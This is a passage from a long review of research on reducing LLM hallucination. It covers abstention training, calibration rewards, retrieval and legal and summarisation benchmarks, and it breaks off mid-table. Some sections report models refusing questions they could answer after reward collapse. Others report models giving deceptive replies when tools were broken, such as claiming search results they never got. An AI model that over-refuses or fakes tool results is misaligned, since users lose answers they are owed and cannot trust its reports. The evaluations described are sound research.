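Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5. Answering an easy question then earns 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that starts by answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, so answering less often overall raises its score. If training reduces its willingness to answer in general before it learns to tell the two kinds of question apart, the model stops answering both. It then produces almost no answers for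 the reward to act on. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't correct this either, because its effect on the decision to answer weakens by the same factor as the reward's.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The collapse disappeared when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which confirms that penalties on hard questions had stopped the model from answering easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter version also stopped answering for about 6,000 steps, then recovered.

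GRPO adds a further problem because it divides rewards by their spread within each group. If a group of eight contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer gets a training signal of −√7 whether the nominal penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers become rare, the size of the penalty no longer matters, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer set the penalty for a 90% threshold.

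These results seem to conflict with TruthRL's success. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL's penalty equals its reward, so this distortion changes nothing, and that its training questions may not have made answering every question a losing policy. One of TruthRL's experiments fits their account. When Wei and colleagues graded the training answers by simple text matching instead of with a language model, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and gave no right answers. Text matching rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering earned less reward than it should have.

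Che and colleagues kept their experimental setup deliberately simple. The model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, and they mixed the questions so that answering all of them would lose points. Results may differ when the model can word its refusals freely. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstention during training to try to avoid such failures.

### Rewarding honest confidence

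Another approach is to make the model answer every question and state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls its version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

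p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is zero when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p of being right, so honesty gives the highest expected reward, p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64 if it states 80% and 0.60 if it states 100%. If it switches to an answer with a 60% chance, its expected reward is at most 0.36.

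The reward needs both parts, because with only the squared gap, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Che and colleagues identified a weakness even in the combined reward. The slope of p² is 2p, so a model gains very little by becoming slightly more accurate on questions it almost never gets right. They recommend giving correctness somewhat more weight than calibration.

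Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several supplied paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 62.1% with RLCR. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 after RLCR. The model's confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better after RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 after ordinary training.

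A model trained with RLCR alone always answers, so to reduce wrong answers through abstention, a developer has to add a confidence threshold and withhold answers below it. Che and colleagues recommend this to avoid collapse. When they trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer everything and report its confidence, the share of questions it answered above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's activations rather than its words, so the result doesn't show that users could rely on a model's stated confidence.

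### The trade-off as a curve

Changing the abstention threshold can make the same model answer every question, almost none, or any share in between. Plotting selective risk against coverage for each threshold gives a risk–coverage curve.

A hypothetical model has answers to 1,000 questions, in five groups of 200. Its confidence in each answer is 95% in one group and 80%, 50%, 20% and 5% in the others. It is perfectly calibrated, so 500 of its answers are right. The table shows points on its curve as the threshold falls. The last column gives the lowest risk that a model with 500 right answers could reach if it separated them perfectly from the wrong ones.

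| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Risk with perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 40% | 350 | 50 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 450 | 150 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 490 | 310 | 38.8% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |

Moving from 100% to 60% coverage removes 350 wrong answers and 50 right ones. The number of right answers never exceeds 500 at any threshold, because abstaining adds no knowledge. Better discrimination would lower the curve, but the risk at 60% coverage could not fall below 16.7% unless the model could answer more questions correctly.

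A model trained to abstain is normally a single point on such a graph, which makes published comparisons hard to interpret. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers, but this doesn't show which is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%.

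They therefore compare methods at the same coverage c and split the risk into parts:

risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. In the example at 60% coverage, r₀ is 0.5 and D is 350/400, so the risk is 0.833 − 0.583, or 25%. If training also corrected a net 30 answers, A would be 30/600 and the risk would fall to 20%.

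Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL outperformed an ordinary model with a filter because its answers were better, which lowered its risk by about 5 points. It was no better at deciding when to abstain. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a filter that measures disagreement among repeated answers.

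In a simpler method, the researchers trained each model only for accuracy and then added a filter based on its activations. At the same coverage, this gave an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning. Accuracy training sometimes damaged the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama, but a probe trained afterwards recovered most of the information. Learning to answer can therefore be separated from learning when to withhold an answer, at least for factual questions and models of this size.

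The filter also gives developers more control, because they can move its threshold at any time, while each new reward for abstention requires another training run. Retraining may also have little effect. Retraining TruthRL with different abstention rewards changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. But in Wei and colleagues' own test on CRAG with documents supplied, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 15.4% to 33.7%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the reward controls the balance between accuracy and errors.

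### Training the model or checking its answers

The October 2026 study by Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in Qwen3-14B. They trained four reinforcement-learning variants, three times each, to answer or abstain at a stated confidence threshold. They also trained the selector mentioned earlier on 8,000 of the original model's answers. The baseline was a filter that used the original model's calibrated estimate of whether its answer was true.

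On TriviaQA, averaged over two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from the filter's 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. As a share of all questions, right answers rose from about 15.6% to 26.4%, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%. Both methods filtered identical answers from the same model, so the difference comes entirely from how well each method told right answers from wrong ones. Much of the gain came at the stricter threshold of 85%, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000.

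Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than a prompt alone did, but the differences among the four variants were inconclusive and varied between runs. Each run used only 504 questions. The reward also had a weakness. If all eight sampled replies to a question contain an answer, a higher penalty threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. Each reward's difference from the average then stays the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold. These results are therefore weak evidence of what a larger training run could achieve.

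In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) worked without training the model, combining an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking with an automatic gate. The gate generated three answers and measured how well they agreed, how much the answer changed when the question was reworded, and how many of its words appeared in the supplied text. If the combined score was too poor, the gate blocked the answer.

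Combining the instruction with the gate cut hallucination from 30–50% to 0–4% across 50 questions in GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The two GPT-4o models also each refused one of the ten answerable questions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. For these two models, the instruction alone did just as well as the combination. The gate alone missed 70% of cases in which two supplied sources disagreed, because the models picked one source and consistently gave its answer.

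The instruction worked less well in a second test. GPT-3.5-turbo received 100 questions without supporting text and abstained on only 62 when told to, while the gate blocked all 100. But the scoring counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so a system that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

### What happens to other skills

The direct test of whether hallucination can be fixed separately from general capability is whether a model keeps its unrelated skills after it is trained to say it does not know. The table lists the main results. "Right" and "wrong" are shares of all questions unless marked otherwise.

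| Method | Model and questions | Wrong | Right | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, in Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, four datasets | 53.1% → 33.5% | 32.1% → 19.9% | School maths: 83.0% → 2.4% |
| TruthRL, in Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, four datasets | 53.1% → 20.5% | 32.1% → 31.0% | School maths: 83.0% → 84.6% |
| Contradiction check, in Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 71.2% → 26.8% | 20% → 18% | Average of eight tests: 68.4 → 69.1 |
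| RLCR, in Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 60.3% → 37.9% | 39.7% → 62.1% | Average of six other datasets: 53.3% → 56.2% |
| Accuracy training added to a filter, in Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA, at 72.7% coverage | 16.9% → 12.8% | 55.8% → 59.9% | Not tested in the main experiments |
| Selector in place of a simpler filter, in Terven and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 4.6% → 4.5% | 15.6% → 26.4% | Answering model unchanged |
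| Instruction and gate, in Hintsanen | GPT-4o-mini, 50 questions | 38% → 0% | 10 → 9 of 10 answerable questions | Not tested |

The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested the widest range of skills. The eight tests in the table cover following instructions, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Scores moved in both directions, with one reasoning score rising from 62.4 to 66.4 and a measure of how precisely the model follows instructions falling from 87.2 to 85.2. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost half a point on average across all ten tests in the study.

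The researchers stopped training if any score dropped by more than 10%, so they would not have reported a version that did serious damage. The result shows that a developer can find a version that hallucinates much less and is otherwise about as capable, which is what matters for separability. It does not show that this kind of training is always safe.

After relabelling, the model declined 91% of the mathematics problems, probably because its training targets were short answers or "I don't know", without any reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers, which taught no abstention, also cut the score, to 16.3%. When Wei and colleagues instead trained the model on its own reasoning, and still used "I don't know" for questions beyond its knowledge, it solved 79.5% of the problems.

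Damani and colleagues saw a milder case. They fine-tuned one model on 500 examples of how to discuss uncertainty before training it with RLCR on mathematics. That model had the best calibration but scored 43.8% on other subjects, compared with 47.8% for the original model and 50.9% for RLCR without the fine-tuning step. They suspect the fine-tuning caused the model to forget.

Other skills got worse only after supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on its own replies, which seems to disturb other skills less. All the tests of other skills used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the same holds for the largest models.

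### New topics, long answers and agents

Training a model to abstain also helps on some new questions. TruthRL trained only on CRAG but also reduced errors on the other three datasets. It abstained on just 2.7% of school mathematics problems, so it had not simply learned to abstain on anything unfamiliar.

A model's habit of saying it does not know transfers to new questions better than the confidence threshold for when to say it. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to a set of questions people had typed into Google. The selector ranked answers better than the baseline filter (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.65), but 43% of the answers it released were wrong. RLCR's gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3 points on HotpotQA to 21 on other datasets. That was still about half the original model's gap, but too large for anyone who needs answers given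 with 90% confidence to be right 90% of the time. A developer who moves a system to a new subject has to check its calibration there.

In long answers, a model can leave out a doubtful claim instead of refusing the whole request. After training by Chen and colleagues, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false or unsupported details.

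The choice of reward matters more here than for short questions. Rewarding the model for the percentage of its claims that sources supported also reduced false claims, but the model learned to fill its replies with safe generalities and irrelevant facts. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of replies, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with this reward, but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

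There is much less evidence about agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. None of the studies in the table tested them, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues name agent tasks as future work. Over-abstention could do more harm there, because one needless refusal can halt the whole task. If an agent stopped needlessly at 2% of steps, and these stops were independent, it would complete a 50-step task only 36% of the time. But an agent that is unsure can also run a test, look something up or ask its user. Training it to recognise when it is unsure may therefore be useful even where a plain "I don't know" would not be.

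### Would people use a model that often abstains?

Some critics accept that developers can train models to abstain but doubt that they will. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that OpenAI's proposed remedy would ruin ChatGPT as a consumer product. Xing suggested that users would leave for a more confident competitor if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Estimating uncertainty also takes extra computation, which is easier to justify in medicine or finance than in a free chatbot.

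This objection concerns demand, so it doesn't show that hallucination is inseparable from a model's general capability. If Xing is right, hallucinations may remain a serious problem for users because companies profit from confident answers.

The 30% figure is a doubtful forecast because many requests, such as rewriting an email, involve few facts that a model could be unsure of. OpenAI has also released a model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, that declined to answer about half the questions in SimpleQA, though everyday questions would prompt far fewer refusals.

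A good abstention can also be more helpful than a bare refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model with 3 billion parameters to decline an unanswerable question and then explain what information is missing or ask the user to clarify. The biographies in Chen and colleagues' study became shorter without losing their correct content. On AlpacaEval, the language model used as a judge preferred the new model's replies to a reference model's 59.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% before. A language model's preferences are only a rough guide to those of paying customers.

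The amount of extra computation depends on the method. Comparing several answers to each question multiplies the computation, but a probe that reads the model's activations adds very little once trained. A company could set a different threshold for abstaining in each product, so that a medical service abstains more readily than a trivia game.

None of this shows how customers would behave if one chatbot abstained more than its rivals. Finding out would take an experiment measuring whether real users return after an honest refusal and after discovering a false answer. The commercial cost of abstaining would also be lower if the assistant could search for the answer when it was unsure.

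## Giving the model documents to answer from

The chatbots that invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation could not search the web. A model with a search tool can answer by copying the title from a library record, even if it never learned the title. In this method, called retrieval, software fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval works with an ordinary model that has already been trained, unlike the designs that keep facts outside the weights from the start of pretraining. If hallucination came only from missing facts, good retrieval would end it without changing the model's skills.

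### From question to citation

In a typical system, software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds stored documents with similar numbers, and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from that text. With web search, the model usually writes the query itself, reads the results and may search again before it answers. Many systems also have the model cite a source for each claim. *AI on Trial*, an article about legal research tools from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that any of these steps can introduce errors.

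Suppose a user asks for the title and date of Kalai's dissertation. The model might search for "Kalai dissertation" and get the thesis of another academic with the same surname. A better query might still miss the right document, because built-in web search reaches only open content (Tay, *MCP Servers and Academic Search*) and can't find a record behind a library login. The search might also return a document with false information, such as a blog post that repeats the title ChatGPT made up.

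Even with the right record in its input, the model might give the date as 2002, because its weights make that year more likely than the 2001 in the record. Or it might name Kalai's supervisor and cite the record, which doesn't list one. Readers will find such errors hard to notice, since the link leads to a real page about the right dissertation.

A developer can't fix all of these failures with one rule. A model that always follows the document will correct outdated information from its weights, but it will also repeat the blog post's invented title. A model that always answers from its weights will avoid the invented title but keep the outdated information. To get both cases right, the model has to identify the more reliable source. Tests of faithfulness seldom measure this, because they usually reward following the supplied document whatever it contains.

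### What search adds

Search helps most with short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, without web access, answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 40% wrongly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered 95.1% correctly with web search, so its wrong answers fell from 40% to at most 4.9%. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so the test can hardly measure further improvement.

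OpenAI also counted false claims in longer answers, such as biographies, with browsing on and off. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, so browsing can't explain most of its advantage. Fan and colleagues put the GPT-5 family's error rate on one of these tests at around 1% even without browsing, and attribute such low rates to the topics being covered extensively on the web. On requests typical of ChatGPT users, with browsing on, gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer replies with a major factual error than o3 did.

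The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. The gains were clearest at low reasoning settings. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had failed on them, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The results also don't separate the effect of browsing from that of better recall.

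In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released FACTS, a suite of tests that compares models from different companies. One test has models answer trivia-style questions from memory, another gives them a web search tool, and a third has them answer only from a long supplied document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores for three leading models of the time.

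| | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Each test has its own questions, so the difference between two columns doesn't measure the gain from search. Within each column, the best and worst models are 46 points apart when answering from memory and only 11 apart with search. Some of the 46-point gap may come from models abstaining on questions they could have answered, because accuracy gives no credit for abstaining. Even so, search seems to make up for much of the difference in what the models have stored.

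Documents can still supply many facts that models don't know. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, where models work without tools, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis reports is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because questions like SimpleQA's had become too easy for models that can search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge opens the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each one exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

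The rates below are shares of the checked claims, except in programming, where they are the share of replies that contain an invented package, import or function.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
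| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, the best result in the study. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

On the research questions, search reduced bad references proportionally more than unsupported content. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. In one of the study's examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

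Some of the remaining errors are partly due to the tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from their search results. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in their error rates. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore be partly due to easier sources rather than more careful reading. But a model that can't open a paper could still report only what it has seen, or tell the user that it could not read the rest, instead of adding details.

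The 30% figure isn't the error rate of everyday searches, because the questions are deliberately hard and a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The judge's decisions about content matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, in a check of about 120 claims from a single subject. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table.

Errors can also carry over within a conversation. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later replies, and 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again. The model's earlier answers are part of the text it works from, so it may rely on a reference it invented as it would on a supplied document. In programming, rates fell over the conversation, probably because the requests became narrower.

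### Legal research and legal work

Law was an early test of the claim that retrieval solves hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, even though they retrieve legal documents before answering. The tools tested were from an earlier generation of products.

HalluHard partly updates that study, from which it takes most of its legal questions. With search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 33.0% of its legal claims and GPT-5.2-thinking in 35.6%. These rates look similar to the old ones, but they are per claim rather than per query, and the models searched the open web rather than a legal database. We therefore can't infer from them whether legal research tools have improved.

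The Legal Agent Benchmark, a newer test from the legal AI company Harvey, measures how well models work from documents they already have. It is built around client matters, each with a closed set of files. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one matter, a fictional $458 million takeover of a software company. The agent has to review eight major contracts and related documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. It passes only if it meets all 57 grading criteria.

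Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies this to 120 private tasks and also checks every piece of work against the source documents. Work receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The table shows selected results from December 2026, each at the model's highest effort setting.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks passed |
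|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Hallucinations explain few of the failures behind the top score of 20.8%. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so they can have lost it credit on at most about 3% of tasks. Most of its failures are explained by the all-or-nothing grading, which requires a model to meet every criterion. If a task had 57 criteria and the model had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them less than 4% of the time.

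Muse Spark 1.3 met a slightly larger share of the criteria than Astra for Law, yet it produced more than 50 times as many material hallucinations. Both models could evidently find and analyse most of what a lawyer needs, so the large difference in how much they added that the files did not support is strong evidence that hallucination is separable from capability in the behavioural sense. Length may account for part of the difference, because a longer memorandum has more chances both to meet a criterion and to include a false claim.

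The best models' rates also suggest that agents can now work very faithfully from supplied files. They don't show that agents can do legal research reliably, because that requires finding the right cases first.

### Whether faithfulness rises with capability

Summarising a supplied text requires almost no stored facts, so it is a cleaner test of faithfulness. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, gives models more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and instructs them to summarise each using only the information in it. A detection model then scores each summary between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles that the model declined to summarise.

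When Vectara introduced this harder test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger reasoner, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. In 2026, Anthropic's smaller models also had lower rates than its larger ones. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces Vectara's May figures, which were 9.8% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for the large Opus 4.7.

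HalluHard ranked Anthropic's three model sizes in the opposite order. Without search, Haiku 4.5 hallucinated in 79.5% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 65.6% and Opus 4.5 in 60.0%. One likely reason is that knowing more helps a model answer HalluHard's questions from memory but doesn't help it summarise an article.

Google's models show a similar split on the FACTS benchmark. *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, a blog post on joshuaberkowitz.us, reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when using search and 35% fewer when answering from memory. But on the supplied-document test, it scored 69.0%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%.

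Reasoning models did better when faithfulness was judged another way, so these results may not mean that training models to reason makes them less faithful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) showed a language model judge several human-annotated replies to the same source. A version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate of 9.78%, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o and 16.44% for Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which reasons at length before answering. GPT-5 in its thinking mode came first in HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a Chinese-language evaluation of 37 models that covered both factual and faithfulness errors.

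The choice of judge matters because not every addition is false. Suppose an article describes a company founded in 1990 that held an anniversary party in 2020, and a summary mentions its 30th anniversary. The summary is correct, but it breaks Vectara's rule against inference. A model that reasons more may draw more such conclusions, and a strict judge may flag them, so the model's measured hallucination rate can include harmless inferences as well as invented facts. Fan and colleagues argue that such tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the supplied text.

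None of these rankings isolates the effect of reasoning, because they compare models that also differ in size, age and training. Fan and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment by turning reasoning on and off in the same model, though the models answered from memory rather than from supplied text. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average hallucination rate of 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. GPT-5.2's average fell from 58.8% to 53.8% with reasoning. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

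Greater reasoning effort also made answers more detailed. The judge extracted 1,267 claims from GPT-5.2's legal answers without reasoning and 1,477 at high effort. More reasoning can make each claim more reliable while increasing the number of claims that could be wrong. The evidence doesn't show that reasoning generally harms faithfulness, or that faithfulness improves automatically as models become more capable.

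### Knowing what to search for

Jackson and colleagues argue in the AA-Omniscience paper that a model needs stored knowledge to search well. In their example, a model with little stored knowledge misreads the acronym MCP and so gives a wrong answer. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

The same letters also stand for Microsoft Certified Professional, an older qualification. A model that chose that meaning would search for exams and training courses, find accurate pages about them and summarise the pages faithfully. The answer would be about the wrong subject, but checking it against its citations would not catch the mistake, because the sources would be good and would support every claim.

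The three FACTS models rank in the same order with search as from memory, and that fits this argument. But the gap between them is much smaller with search, which suggests that a model can do well without having stored most of the answers. It needs to know enough to understand the question and recognise a relevant result.

A model could also avoid the MCP error without having learned what the acronym means, by recognizing that it is ambiguous and looking it up first. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but good restraint may suit work with tools, because they can recognize when to pass a question on. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of their questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

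A model that decides when to search for documents has to recognise what it doesn't know, just as it does when deciding whether to abstain. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to guess about the obscure items and abstain on the invented ones. But a search would help most with the obscure items, because there is information about them to find.

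### Admitting that a search has failed

Sometimes the answer isn't in the documents, or the search tool doesn't work. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) tested the first situation with 204 questions about figures that a long document did not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, Kimi K2.6 94.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%.

When a tool breaks, a model may make up what it would have found, and grading answers only as right or wrong rewards that guess just as it does without search. To train GPT-5, OpenAI set tasks in which tools were missing or returned errors, and rewarded the model for saying that it could not finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave a deceptive reply 11% of the time, while o3 did so 61% of the time. On questions about charts with the images removed, the rates were 9% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for o3.

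OpenAI ran a similar "Broken Search Tool" test on GPT-6 Astra. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such deception, and the published ratio doesn't measure how often either model would fail in ordinary use.

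Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its result alone can't show whether honesty about a failed search can improve separately from general skill. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model that OpenAI released the same month, is a better comparison. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at debugging research problems, and lower at optimising low-level code. Yet on an updated version of the broken-search test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. The two models differ in other ways too, but the improvement evidently didn't require better scores on those technical tasks.

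Retrieval can fix errors that come from missing facts without improving the model's general capability, as the SimpleQA results show most clearly. The model still has to interpret a contract, judge whether a blog post is trustworthy, and notice when a search has returned nothing useful. A more capable model may do some of this better, but the legal and summarising tests show that it won't necessarily. The broken-search results suggest that developers can at least make models better at admitting when information is missing, without waiting for more capable ones.

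## What happens to reliability as models grow

If a model could become more reliable only by becoming more capable, reliability and capability should improve together from small models to large ones and from older models to newer ones. Neither side has published a full list of predictions, but the table shows what each position implies.

| As models grow | If hallucination is a separate defect | If reliability comes only with capability |
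|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rises | Rises |
| Hallucination rate | Has no fixed link to size, and changes when developers change the training | Falls, and is similar in equally capable models |
| Overall error share | Can fall with or without a rise in accuracy | Falls only as accuracy rises |
| Errors about things that do not exist | Can be rare in a small model and common in a large one | Become rarer with size |

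On both views, accuracy should rise as models grow, because larger models store more facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute hallucination to the transformer itself, so they would expect models of every size to keep inventing details.

The predictions of the "separate defect" view are easier to satisfy because they allow the hallucination rate to rise, fall or stay the same. A close link between accuracy and hallucination rate would count against the view if it held whatever developers did.

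### An early test in which larger models did worse

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, which many people wrongly believe causes arthritis. The largest models were generally the least truthful, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

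A larger model imitates its training text more closely, including the misconceptions in it. When Lin and colleagues turned the TruthfulQA questions into ordinary trivia by changing a few words, larger models did better than smaller ones. The test also favoured small models in two ways. It counted "No comment" as truthful, so a model could score well without giving useful information, and the researchers had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 model reliably got right.

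Inverse scaling on these questions did not last. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5 but improved a great deal after post-training, so most of the gain came from post-training rather than from a more capable base model. The report also showed that the model's calibration got worse after post-training, so a model can learn to reject common myths without getting better at judging its own answers. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and later models may have seen its answers in training, so their scores are weaker evidence.

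### Released models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a more recent test, and its published figures let us separate knowledge from guessing. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, so it answered 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it failed to answer correctly, which is 37/43, or about 86%.

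Artificial Analysis, in its highlights, gives Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on version 1.1, a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the model's accuracy is a, then a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a = 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. The model therefore answers about 5% of all questions incorrectly (0.11 × 0.41).

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Overall error share | Index |
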